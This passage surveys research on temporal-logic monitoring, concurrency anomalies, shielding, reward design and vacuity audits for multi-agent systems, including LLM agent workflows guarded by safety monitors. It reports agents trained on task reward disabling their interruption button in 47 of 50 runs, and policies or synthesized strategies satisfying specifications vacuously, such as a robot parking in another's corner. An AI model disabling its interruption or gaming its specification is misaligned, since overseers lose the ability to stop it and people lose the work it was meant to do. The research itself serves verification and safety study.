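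To evaluate such formulas, each agent stores the latest truth values it knows of their subformulas for every other agent. It attaches these values and its counters to its messages, and the receiver copies the entries for which the sender's counters are ahead. Bollig proved that the result always agrees with the definition of the formula and checked the main proof in the proof assistant Lean.

The logic is part of ZipperGen, a Python framework in which a programmer describes the whole workflow and the software derives a program for each agent. In the code-review example with four agents, monitoring took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The time is negligible compared with how long a language model takes to answer, but the added data grows with the number of agents. With 16 conditions, it rose from 1.1 kilobytes for 2 agents to 17 kilobytes for 32.

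Bollig also asked GPT-6 Astra to write workflows with such conditions from short descriptions. All six final versions gave the right result in every test. In one run, the model first put "since" outside the @ operator, which applied it to the wrong agent's history, but corrected the mistake after its own tests exposed it. The experiments examine the overhead of monitoring the conditions and whether a model can write them, but not whether teams make better decisions with them.

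### Correct agents, wrong result

Outdated information also causes failures when no message is late. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records one such failure on a live computing cluster. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to set up a small trial copy of one service for the next release.

A first listed the affected services. B then read its service's version, which was still the faulty one, and created the trial copy from it. A repaired the services on its list, which did not include the copy. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive live traffic at the next release.

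If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the correct version. Database engineers call a result serializable if running the same tasks one at a time, in some order, would have produced it. Agents without coordination passed 13% of trials on ten workloads designed to cause conflicts.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* *Systems*, defines four such anomalies precisely and used TLC to find a short example of each:

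- Stale generation: an agent reads a value, another agent changes it while the first is composing its answer, and the first then acts on the old value.
- Phantom tool: an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call.
- Causal cascade: an agent relies on the result of an operation that the system later cancels.
- Tool-effect reordering: the effects of an agent's actions occur in a different order from the one it intended.

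In an example of stale generation, an agent reads a travel date of 14 June and starts preparing a flight booking. The user then changes the date to 21 June, but the agent still books the flight for 14 June.

Khan's detectors use a log of what each operation read and wrote, and when. Let commit_i(c) mean that agent i completes an operation based on item c, and let change(c) mean that another agent gives c a value different from the one i read. The requirement to avoid stale generation is G(commit_i(c) → (¬change(c) S read_i(c))). Khan used a program verifier to prove that the stale-generation detector reports exactly the cases that fit the definition of stale generation. The causal-cascade detector can raise false alarms, because ordinary logs may not record which operations the system cancelled.

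The table shows how often stale generation occurred. The first five rows are from tests with GPT-4o, and the last is from MAST, a public collection of runs by multi-agent systems.

| Setting | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|
| A planner, then an executor | 1 of 100 |
| Three agents handling a support ticket | 35 of 100 |
| An editor and a reviewer sharing a document | 100 of 100 |
| A planner, an executor and a monitor with a shared workspace | 90 of 100 |
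| Five other team designs without shared state | 0 of 500 |
| MAST runs | 0 of 600 |

The rate depends almost entirely on whether agents share something they can change. Khan designed the editor and reviewer to read the document at the same time, which guaranteed their 100% rate.

Researchers disagree about how common these problems are. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* that many apparent communication failures are really concurrency problems. Their evidence includes the 36.9% of MAST failures classed as misalignment between agents, which they trace to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan's detector found no stale generation in any MAST run it could read, which counts against that interpretation. But it could read only 600 of the 1,242 runs, and few of those had the kind of shared state in which stale generation can occur.

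A stale read doesn't always change an agent's decision. Khan gave agents the same prompt again with the up-to-date value and compared their decisions. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, the support-ticket engineer's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100. Counting violations in the editor and reviewer sessions would therefore overstate the harm by a factor of more than three, because only 43 of the 143 affected a decision.

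Prevention adds overhead. One method makes agents lock whatever they read, and another lets them work without locks but repeats an operation if its inputs have changed. In Khan's tests, repeating operations added about 8% to token use in one workload and no detectable amount in the others. Locking raised the cost of ticket handling by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Lyu and colleagues found that both methods performed much worse on their workloads, where conflicts were frequent. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 4% faster than running the agents one at a time. Repeating whole tasks was slower than that and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Their own system notifies an agent when a value it has read changes, and the agent decides which of its actions to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time, and correctness was within 5% of that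 baseline. The two studies are compatible, since Khan found in a separate test that each repetition requires about one extra answer, so the total number of extra answers depends on how often agents conflict.

### Monitors that trade information

Bollig's agents attach monitoring data to every message. Where communication uses many resources or data is private, monitors may have to be more selective about what they share. *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) describes monitors that each have their own formula, a partial view of the system and a limit on how much they can share.

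In the smart-home example, one monitor has data on the kitchen, another on where the residents are, and a third on the laundry. The second has to check G((¬asleep ∧ bathroom) → coffee), which requires the coffee machine to be running whenever somebody is awake and in the bathroom. This monitor has no data on the coffee machine. An ordinary monitor treats any missing label as false, so it reports a violation even when the coffee is being made. A monitor with six possible verdicts can indicate that missing data may be responsible, but it still can't determine whether the formula holds.

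Catta and colleagues let the monitors exchange labels. The kitchen monitor might offer data on the coffee machine in return for data on whether the residents are asleep, which it needs to evaluate a formula about the gas valve. A central program collects the requests and uses model checking to look for a set of exchanges that meets them within the budget. The agreement lasts for a fixed number of events, after which monitors without a final verdict negotiate again.

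A monitor returns an "undefined" verdict when missing data makes a formula impossible to settle. On 10,000 randomly generated formulas, monitors that shared information avoided this verdict in 9,020 cases, compared with 5,760 for monitors that did not. Random formulas may not resemble those that engineers write, so the size of the gain in practice is uncertain. The rules also allow exchanges only when both sides gain, so a monitor with no data useful to others receives none, however important its own formula is.

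### Errors in the recorded events

A monitor can reach the wrong verdict if a label is incorrect, even when it receives every label it needs. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, tested this with a workflow for handling computer incidents. One monitor received only yes-or-no labels and used temporal logic to check that approval and a backup point were recent enough before a repair, and that no report contained secret data. The other monitor had no record of earlier events but read each report's text and destination.

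The test consisted of seven constructed sequences with 34 requests, 6 of them unsafe. Without monitors, all 6 unsafe requests went through. With either monitor alone, 2 went through, and with both, none did. Neither monitor blocked a safe request. One unsafe request was a report that contained a secret but was labelled "not secret". The temporal monitor evaluated its formula correctly but let the report pass, and only the monitor that read the text stopped it.

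A second test required each report to have approval for the specific incident it covered. The approvals came from the local workflow, and the reports went out through MCP, a standard for connecting models to external tools.

| Events given to the temporal monitor | Unsafe reports sent, of 6 | Safe reports blocked, of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow and MCP events, separated by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident number | 1 | 0 |
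| MCP events only | 0 | 2 |

Without the incident number, a monitor cannot distinguish an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B from an approval and a report that are both for B. The first sequence is unsafe and the second is safe, so no monitor can be right about both. Ferrando turns this into a general condition that any two runs producing the same observations must have the same correct verdict. When the monitor received only MCP events, these included no approvals, so it blocked even the legitimate reports.

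Leaving out events can also change the meaning of a time limit. If approval must have come within the last six steps and the monitor doesn't receive an agent's diagnostic steps, an old approval appears more recent than it is. The same problem affects every F≤k formula that counts recorded events.

Labels must also distinguish an attempt from its effect. If an agent requests an unapproved repair and the monitor blocks it, G ¬unapproved_request is permanently violated, even though no unapproved repair has taken place. A system that blocked requests whenever this formula was violated would reject every later request, including approved ones. Ferrando's temporal monitor instead checks whether the current request is permissible given the events so far, while a separate record keeps the failed attempt.

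## Training cooperative agents on the property itself

Designers can put a property that matters into the reward. If a team were rewarded for taking turns, its average would be high only if it took turns, and evaluators could go back to comparing averages. But it is easy to make mistakes when writing such a reward by hand, as with the dining philosophers' reward, which could be higher when nobody ate. Several groups therefore derive the reward from a temporal formula, or use the formula to restrict what the agents can do.

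### What a reward can express

The standard reward R(s, a) depends only on the current state and joint action. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) restates a well-known theorem about such rewards for the case of cooperative teams. If the number of states is finite, every agent sees the full state and the return is discounted, then at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. If no policy of this kind satisfies a given property, then for any reward R(s, a), at least one optimal policy violates that property.

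Strict alternation in the corridor is a simple example. Suppose the state doesn't record which robot crossed last, so it is the same at every step. Let the reward be a when A crosses and b when B crosses. Alternating earns an average of (a + b)/2, which is at most the larger of a and b. Always sending the robot with the higher reward earns that larger amount. So no choice of a and b makes alternation better than both of the policies that starve a robot.

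Adding memory solves this. If the state records which robot crossed last, the reward can be 1 each time the other robot crosses, and alternation becomes the best policy. The memory can also be the current state of a monitor. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) proves that, for a single agent and formulas on finite traces, a policy can achieve the best result using only the states of the environment and the monitor.

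*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to teams with several LTL formulas. Its algorithm, Almanac, maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying each formula. Like an average return, this sum can be high even when the team often fails one formula. With equal weights, a team that always satisfies one formula and satisfies another 30% of the time scores higher than a team that satisfies each 60% of the time.

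### Turning liveness into an average

For absolute liveness properties, the right reward makes average reward a reliable guide to whether the property holds. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues give a method for this in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. A property is in this class if some trace satisfies it and every satisfying trace still satisfies it after any finite sequence of steps is added to the front. F in_B and G F in_B qualify, but bounded waiting doesn't, and neither does conflict avoidance, because a collision at the front would violate it.

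The method uses an automaton that reads an infinite trace and has some transitions marked as accepting. A trace satisfies the property if the automaton can take accepting transitions infinitely often while reading it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for any other.

Suppose both robots must cross infinitely often, or G F in_A ∧ G F in_B. A suitable automaton waits for A to cross, then for B, and then starts again, moving on by at most one stage per step. B's crossing at the end of each round is the accepting transition. If each of the four corridor policies repeats its 12 steps forever, the averages are:

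| Policy | Average task reward | Average reward from the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| P1, alternating | 1 | 1/2 |
| P2, only A | 1 | 0 |
| P3, colliding | 1 | 1/4 |
| P4, blocks of six | 1 | 1/12 |

The new average separates all four policies, so part of the problem with average reward comes from the reward rather than the averaging. But P3 still scores higher than P4 despite its collisions, because the formula does not cover collisions.

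Some automata can get stuck. An automaton checking "p eventually stays true forever, or eventually stays false forever" has to guess which will happen, and it can't undo a wrong guess. The learning algorithm is guaranteed to work only if every state can be reached from every other, so Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton and gives a negative reward c. Resetting doesn't change whether the trace satisfies the property, because everything before the last reset is only a finite beginning.

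The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. There are finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the states of the environment and the automaton, so among those that never stop resetting, one spends the smallest share of its steps on resets, p_min. A policy that resets in a share p of its steps earns at most pc + (1 − p) on average. If c is below −1/p_min, this is negative for every policy that never stops resetting, while a policy that stops earns at least 0. The best of these policies therefore resets only finitely often. If its average is positive, it keeps taking accepting transitions and satisfies the property with probability 1. p_min depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know, so in practice an engineer has to guess a suitable penalty.

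Combining such a property with the task reward creates another difficulty. Kazemi and colleagues give an example that fits a robot that earns 1 for every step it works but must visit a charging station infinitely often. If each visit takes two steps away from work, working k steps between visits earns an average of k/(k + 2), or 0.83 for k = 10 and 0.98 for k = 100. The robot can reach the maximum of 1 and still satisfy the property, but only if the gaps between visits grow without limit. The best policy by both criteria therefore violates bounded waiting for every bound.

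### Splitting a safety rule among agents

Safety properties such as conflict avoidance need a different approach, because later actions cannot undo a violation. One option is a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions before the agents take them, during and after training. A central shield can check the whole joint action, but agents that act independently each need their own shield.

Adalat and colleagues' smallest example is essentially the corridor. Each robot can enter or wait, and the only unsafe combination is for both to enter. A central shield allows the other three combinations. A naive split of the shield allows each robot only the actions that are safe whatever the other does. Entering is unsafe if the other robot also enters, so both robots have to wait at every step. This prevents collisions but also stops them from delivering anything.

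Separate shields allow every combination of the actions they allow individually. If A and B may each enter or wait, both may enter at once, which is unsafe. To prevent this, any split must also rule out at least one of the three safe combinations, and the choice of which one matters.

Adalat and colleagues choose with a contract, which gives each agent a temporal formula that the others can rely on it to satisfy. If B's formula is G ¬in_B, A can enter at any time. In the corridor, this contract allows the highest return of any safe policy, but it starves B. With labels for whose turn it is, a fairer contract would be G(turn_B → ¬in_A) for A and G(turn_A → ¬in_B) for B. Return alone would not distinguish the two contracts, because it is the same for P1 and P2.

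A contract must pass two checks before training starts. First, the agents' formulas must together imply the shared safety formula. Then an algorithm combines a finite model of the environment with one monitor per agent and works out whether the agents can keep to the contract:

1. Start with all combined states in which no agent has broken its formula.
2. Delete each state where no choice of allowed actions, with at least one for every agent, is certain to keep the team within the remaining states.
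3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

The contract passes if the starting state remains. The agents may rely on each other in a circle, because the algorithm checks all their formulas together. They don't need to communicate during the run if each can work out its allowed actions from what it observes.

In the game Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety formula requires the runner always to have a way back until it reaches the goal. The contract requires each holder not to leave its plate before then and the runner to satisfy the original formula. Without the requirements on the holders, the runner can't guarantee a way back, so the ordinary shield in the comparison never lets it through the doors. The contract's advantage over that shield is therefore largely a result of the setup.

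For most of the games, the algorithm certified several contracts. In a foraging game, 390 of 4,097 candidates passed, and in a game about a line of cars, 22 of 12,001 did. The learner trains under one contract for a few episodes at a time and picks those with the best recent return more and more often. Return has to guide the choice because some certified contracts are safe but earn little. This happened in the foraging game, where the safety formula forbids failed attempts to load food.

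The experiments covered six games, with three random seeds and a million steps per run. In the three games where an ordinary split was possible, agents with contracts achieved higher returns than agents with ordinary shields, approaching those of a centrally controlled team with a shield. Adalat and colleagues plot return and violations as curves without giving final numbers, so the size of these gains is hard to judge. Their discussion of the results also leaves out the unshielded learners, some of which were penalised for violations.

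As long as the model of the environment is accurate, a theorem rules out violations by the agents with contracts, both during and after training. There is no similar guarantee for return. The best safe policy is available only if one of the certified contracts allows it, and even then the learner may not find it.

### Dividing the blame for a shared violation

When no accurate model is available for a shield, a common alternative is to penalise violations during training. In a team, the designer must then decide which agent to penalise. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) consider three agents that push a shared load around obstacles. If the load hits an obstacle and all three receive the same penalty, their corrections may conflict and leave them deadlocked.

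SafeDiSTL starts from a signal temporal logic formula that requires the load to stay clear of obstacles throughout the episode. The team receives a penalty only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode, and the penalty is equal to the increase. If the load overlaps an obstacle by 0, 2, 1 and 5 centimetres at successive steps, the penalties are 0, 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the worst violation, 5.

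The method then divides each charge among the agents. It calculates how strongly a small change in each agent's action would affect the robustness of the whole episode, and sets the shares in proportion. This requires a simulator that can provide these derivatives. Because the shares depend only on the size of the effect, not its direction, an agent pulling the load away from the obstacle could receive as large a share as one pushing it in. Zheng and colleagues suggest taking direction into account in future work.

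The table compares SafeDiSTL with MAPPO, which learns from the task reward alone, and MAPPO-L, which adds an undivided penalty. Figures are means over six training runs with 500 test episodes each.

| Obstacles | Method | Return | Reached the goal | No contact | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPPO | 133.7 | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 1 | MAPPO-L | 105.5 | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 125.8 | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |
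| 3 | MAPPO | 106.5 | 17.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 | MAPPO-L | 98.8 | 17.1% | 21.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 104.1 | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's return is 6% below MAPPO's, but it avoids contact about eight times as often. Zheng and colleagues report that SafeDiSTL succeeds safely up to 5.1 times as often as other methods that penalise violations. MAPPO did slightly better than those methods here, so SafeDiSTL succeeds safely four times as often as the best alternative. With three obstacles, the load still hit something in more than 80% of SafeDiSTL's episodes, although the agents had been trained to avoid contact.

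In a separate traffic simulation, SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, and the central area spent 0.3% as much time over its vehicle limit as it did under MAPPO.

### Properties that compare runs

All the formulas so far are true or false of one run. A hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of runs. HyperLTL, a logic for such requirements, adds "for every trace" (∀τ) and "there is a trace" (∃τ) to LTL, and marks each label with the trace it belongs to.

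A fairness requirement for the corridor could be that the robots' names make no difference. For every possible run, there must be another in which A and B have swapped roles:

∀τ ∃τ′ G((in_A in τ ↔ in_B in τ′) ∧ (in_B in τ ↔ in_A in τ′)).

P1 violates this formula if A always goes first, because the run that begins with B never occurs. Tossing a coin before each episode to decide which robot starts would satisfy it. But a policy that tosses a coin to choose one robot and then sends only that robot also satisfies the formula, even though the other robot never gets a turn in that episode. Equal treatment across runs and turn-taking within a run therefore need separate formulas.

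*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents on HyperLTL formulas, with each trace standing for one agent's path. For a formula of the form ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, it learns a policy for the first agent and a function that produces the second agent's path in response to the first's. The reward at each step is the robustness of the formula on the paths so far.

In one experiment, two agents had to reach their goals on a grid without occupying the same cell. Hsu and colleagues compared a standard learner trained on hand-written rewards, the same learner with a shield, and the same learner trained on the formula. The figures are averages over ten training runs of 1,000 episodes.

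| Map | Standard, steps / collisions | Shield, steps / collisions | HypRL, steps / collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 / 0.19 | 17.4 / 0 | 7.6 / 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 / 0.28 | 75.2 / 0 | 11.9 / 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 / 0.01 | 11.5 / 0 | 12.5 / 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 / 0.20 | 33.5 / 0 | 23.2 / 0 |

HypRL's agents reached their goals in fewer steps than the shielded agents on three of the four maps. On two of those three, they collided about as often as the standard learner, given the large margins of error. The experiment is also a weak test of hyperproperties, because Hsu and colleagues first trained the agents separately and, for that stage, replaced the quantifier "there is" with "for every".

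Some of the collisions may occur because robustness takes only the smallest margin among the requirements. In this experiment, the margin is −1 for a collision and 1 minus the closest distance so far for a goal. If two agents collide when one agent's closest distance to its goal so far is ten cells, the margins are −1 and −9, so the reward is −9, as it would have been without the collision. The collision lowers the reward only once both agents have come within a cell of their goals, which may be long after the step that caused it.

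### Checking a trained team

HypRL's collisions and SafeDiSTL's results with three obstacles show that a property still needs checking on fresh runs after agents have trained on it. The policy changes during training, so violations counted then come from a mixture of policies. An evaluator should freeze the final policy and test it against the original yes-or-no formula, since the training signal may be a smoothed or weighted version of that formula. If a model of the environment is available, a model checker can give a more exact comparison. Hammond and colleagues used PRISM this way to evaluate Almanac.

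If the evaluator used earlier runs to choose among trained teams, the final test should also use new runs. Suppose 20 teams each violate a formula in 1% of episodes, and the evaluator tests each for 100 episodes. About seven will show no violations by luck. Choosing one of the seven and reporting its result from those episodes would make it look safer than the other 13, though all 20 have the same violation rate.

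When agents run with a shield, fresh runs mainly test whether the shield's model was accurate. The number of actions the shield blocked is better evidence about the policy, as are the rejected operations of the language-model agents in TraceFix.

Formulas left out of training can reveal problems that the formulas used in training do not. Under the contract G ¬in_B, the corridor team has no collisions and the highest possible return, and only a formula about B's waiting time exposes the problem. An evaluator can hold a few such formulas out of training. Once engineers add one to the reward or the contract to fix what it revealed, it is no longer an independent test, and the evaluator needs another.

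## Policies that satisfy a formula without doing what it asks

The formula G(request → F grant) requires a grant after every request, so a team that never makes a request passes without a single grant. Such satisfaction is called vacuous because the formula holds even though part of it has no effect on the result. The same happened in the corridor, where robot A never had to wait under P2. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant gave the first formal definition of vacuity in 1994, for formulas whose "if" part never becomes true.

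Hardware engineers often run into this problem. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes a team at IBM that found about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first checks of a new design, and that every such pass pointed to a real mistake. The rate can be much lower in published specifications. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) reports 2 vacuous properties out of 207 in a suite of programs for industrial controllers.

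Learning adds another cause, because an agent influences which situations arise and can learn to satisfy "if this happens, do that" by avoiding the situation. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes an audit that detects this in policies trained with temporal logic. All its experiments use a single agent in a small simulated world, so they do not show how common the problem is in teams, but the measurements work on traces from any number of agents.

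### Two routes across a frozen lake

FrozenLake is a standard grid world in which an agent walks to a goal without falling into holes. Bacchiani adds two marked cells, act and reset, and the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The last clause requires the agent to visit reset after stepping on act. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses act and later reset, while the other avoids act. Both earn the same return and satisfy the formula with probability 1, but only the first does what the last clause describes.

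To tell them apart, the audit replaces reset with "false", as if reset could never happen, and checks whether each trace still satisfies the formula. The substitution turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids act still satisfies this stronger formula, so its reset clause was vacuous. The other path violates it, so it needed the reset to satisfy the original.

The same test works for any part of a formula. The evaluator replaces the part with the constant that makes the formula harder to satisfy, which is "false" if the part is under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd. In G(request → F grant), replacing grant with "false" gives G ¬request. The left side of an implication counts as negated, so replacing request with "true" gives G F grant.

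The conditional vacuity score of a part is the share of successful traces that also satisfy the strengthened formula. Suppose an agent makes 12 attempts and falls into a hole in two of them. Of the ten successful traces, eight never visit act and two visit act and then reset. The score is 8/10, or 0.8. The two failures are excluded because the score measures how the agent succeeds, so a policy that never succeeds has no score. With only ten successful traces, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.44 to 0.97.

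### Did the agent have a choice?

A policy can score highly because part of the formula was never exercised. Ball and Kupferman distinguish weak vacuity, where the available tests never exercised that part, from strong vacuity, where no run of the system could. More tests can resolve weak vacuity but not strong vacuity. A learned policy also raises the question of whether a different policy could have exercised that part in the same environment.

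Bacchiani answers this question with the environmental floor, the lowest vacuity score a policy can achieve while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. If the floor in the example above were 0.8, the agent would have had no better option. If it were 0, the policy would account for the whole 0.8. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because the path through act and reset is as good as the other.

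Calculating the floor exactly requires a complete, finite model of the environment, which is rarely available for a team of neural networks. An evaluator can still put an upper limit on the floor by finding one joint policy that satisfies the formula and exercises the clause, which shows that the environment allows both.

A policy that scores highly by avoiding a clause's trigger isn't necessarily at fault. Bacchiani recommends preferring, or retraining towards, a policy that exercises the clause. That makes sense if the clause describes useful work, but if its trigger is a near-collision or an equipment failure, most designers would want the agent to avoid it. They would still lack evidence of how the agent would behave if the trigger occurred anyway. Bacchiani also suggests tests that force the trigger, which provide this evidence without encouraging the agent to cause such events.

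### Six explanations for the same report

The audit sorts results into six regimes:

| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use the clause differently, depending on the training method | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role under every training method | A taxi that never triggers a maintenance rule |
| Attenuation | The role varies, but not with the training method | Office deliveries in either of two orders |
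| Reward–satisfaction trade-off | The policy with the highest return is not the one that best satisfies the formula | An agent that can disable its own interruption |
| Learnability or stability split | Only some training methods reliably find a satisfying policy | Two grid worlds with coloured targets |
| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause and retraining would not be a valid test | A collection of published formulas |

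Bacchiani compared three training methods. The first uses only the task reward. The sparse method gives a reward at the end of each episode that satisfies the formula, and the shaped method adds rewards for progress towards satisfying it. In FrozenLake, with 50 training runs per method, sparse training gave vacuity scores 0.24 higher on average than those of comparable policies. Shaped training gave scores 0.17 lower, and the task reward alone made no clear difference. Bacchiani also proves that the sparse and shaped rewards have the same best policies, so the gap must come from which of these policies the learner finds. FrozenLake is the study's only example of training that gave higher vacuity scores than those of comparable policies.

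In the taxi world, all the policies avoided the maintenance trigger. This doesn't prove that the environment forced them to, since they may all have learned the same easy route. In the office world, the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order, and each order went unused in about half the runs. This is harmless, because one option in a "this or that" formula normally goes unused.

The interruption example shows why a satisfaction rate should be compared with the highest rate the environment allows. Agents trained on the task reward disabled their interruption button in 47 of 50 runs, and those policies never satisfied the formula. Agents trained with the other two methods never disabled the button but satisfied the formula only half the time, which is the maximum in that environment. An evaluator who required 90% would reject both kinds of policy, although the second kind satisfies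 the formula as often as the environment allows.

The methods differed most in whether agents learned to satisfy the formula at all. In one of the coloured-target worlds, shaped training succeeded in all 28 runs. The other two methods failed in all 28, even after a million episodes with the task reward and two million with the sparse reward. In the second world, shaped training succeeded in all 11 runs and the other two methods never did.

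### Weakening a clause and training again

An ablation removes a clause from the formula and trains again to see whether the policy changes. It is a limited test of whether the clause influenced training. Suppose that every trace satisfying the original formula also satisfies the weaker formula without the clause, and that some policy satisfies the original with probability 1. That policy also satisfies the weaker formula with probability 1, so it earns the maximum reward in both versions of the training, whether the reward is sparse or shaped.

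Dropping the reset clause from the FrozenLake formula is such a case. Both paths are perfect before and after the change, so a learner could end up on either one with either formula. The clause may have guided the original learner even if the two learned policies are the same, and a difference between them may only mean that the learner chose differently between two equally good paths. A consistent difference over many runs would show that the change affected learning, but not that the weaker formula required different behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply when no policy satisfies the strong formula with certainty, as in the interruption example.

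For a valid comparison, Bacchiani trained agents on two objectives that no policy can satisfy together. One required a visit to act and the other forbade it, and both allowed the same task return. In 50 runs of each, every agent learned its own objective, and the two groups visited clearly different cells (p = 0.0005). This difference is unsurprising because the objectives demanded opposite behaviour. It shows the method can detect an influence when there is one, but does not show how much the reset clause influenced the original agents.

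The difficulty is common in published work. Bacchiani examined 173 formulas from two earlier projects on learning with temporal logic. The formulas contain 4,526 parts that one could try to weaken, but only 631 (14%) passed a basic screen. Many of the others failed because weakening them produced the same formula as weakening some other part. No agents were trained on these formulas, so the figures describe the ablation experiment and don't measure how many policies satisfy the formulas vacuously.

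### Vacuity in a team

In the corridor, the strengthening test shows that policy P2 avoids conflict vacuously. Replacing in_A with "true" in the conflict formula G ¬(in_A ∧ in_B) gives the stronger formula G ¬in_B, which P2 satisfies because it never sends B. P1 and P4 also avoid conflict but violate the stronger formula, because both robots use the corridor.

Whether the test detects vacuity depends on how the evaluator writes the formula. Philosophers who never touch a fork satisfy G ¬deadlock, but the test misses this if deadlock is a single proposition. Replacing deadlock with "true" gives G false, which no trace satisfies, so the score is 0 for any team. If the formula instead defines deadlock as five conditions joined by "and", each saying that one philosopher holds exactly one fork, the evaluator can replace each condition with "true" separately. An idle table satisfies all five of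 the resulting formulas, so the test detects the vacuity.

The floor also depends on which agents' policies may change. If robot A never asks robot B for anything, B cannot make G(request → F grant) less vacuous, so the floor is 1 when A's policy is fixed. It can be 0 if both policies may change.

A recording's robustness can also be vacuous. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines vacuity for single recordings. Suppose a rule requires two drones that come within 2 metres of each other to be more than 5 metres apart at some point in the next three seconds. If they stay 40 metres apart throughout, the robustness is 38 metres. The drones never had to perform the manoeuvre, so this large margin measures only how far they were from triggering the rule.

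In a team, one agent can also satisfy its formula vacuously by stopping another from doing its task. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a small maze, each of which should keep visiting its own two corners. The first robot's formula requires this only if the second robot keeps visiting its own corners. A standard tool computed a strategy from this formula in which the first robot waits until the second moves to the upper half of the maze, then drives to one of the second robot's corners and parks there forever. The second robot can no longer visit that corner, so the condition is false and the formula holds, although neither robot does its job.

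No learning took place here, but an agent rewarded for satisfying the same formula would have no reason to avoid this strategy. Majumdar and colleagues also require that the second robot always still be able to reach its corners. A monitor can't check this on a single trace, because it depends on what could happen as well as what did. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) discusses the same weakness and lists "Cooperate!" among the goals a good system should meet in addition to correctness. On recorded traces, an evaluator can at least report separately whether the formula's condition and its requirement were met. In the maze, this would show that both robots stopped visiting their corners.

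### A drone property that checks almost nothing

One of the 18 properties of the drone team is vacuous for a simpler reason. In Farooq and Iqbal's *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), property C3 is meant to check that the team learns of a discovered target. Its printed form requires a probability of at least 85% for

F(found → F team_aware).

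A single step at which `found` is false satisfies the formula. If `found` marks the moment of discovery, the formula can fail only when the drones discover something at every step of the episode. If `found` stays true after the first discovery, the formula can fail only when a drone detects a target at the start. With five drones placed at random, this happens in at most about 40% of episodes, so at least about 60% satisfy the formula before any drone has found anything.

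The intended formula was probably

G(found → F team_aware),

which requires the team to become aware after every discovery. The two properties printed just before C3 have this form. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, 29 researchers got 28% of their translations from English wrong. Their most common mistake was to leave out a G. Replacing one operator with another was rare, so C3 may be a simple typing error, perhaps only in the printed table.

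The strengthening test distinguishes the two versions. Replacing team_aware with "false" turns the printed formula into F ¬found. If found marks the moment of discovery, nearly every trace satisfies this formula, so the vacuity score is close to 1. The version with G becomes G ¬found, which holds only if the drones find nothing during the whole episode. The team captures at least one target in 97.8% of episodes, and presumably has to find a target to capture it. If the G version met its 85% threshold, its vacuity score would therefore be below 0.03.

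Adding the G would not fix the team_aware label. Under its published definition, the label is true if one other drone sends the code for "found" within ten steps of the discovery, even if the remaining three drones have no information about the discovery.

The strengthening test can also fail to flag a property that checks very little. C2 requires that whenever a drone receives a message, it later changes its action. Messages arrive, so the test counts the clause as exercised. But a drone that moves around a grid for 200 steps will eventually change direction, even if the messages have no effect on it. Running the team with scrambled messages would show whether the messages affect what the drones do.

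### A satisfaction rate is also an average

A satisfaction rate is also an average, the mean score when each episode gets 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 for violating it. It therefore has some of the same weaknesses as average reward. As with the drones' collisions, a low average failure rate can hide a few bad starting positions. Two formulas that each hold in 90% of episodes may hold together in as few as 80%. A total such as 16 of 18 properties satisfied is cruder still, because it counts a rule about collisions the same as one about dividing up roles.

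Returns and verdicts differ even before they are averaged. Extra deliveries can offset a collision in a return, but not in a verdict on conflict avoidance. The failed episodes also remain identifiable, so an evaluator can sort them by starting position or by agent. Most of this advantage is lost when only a percentage is reported.

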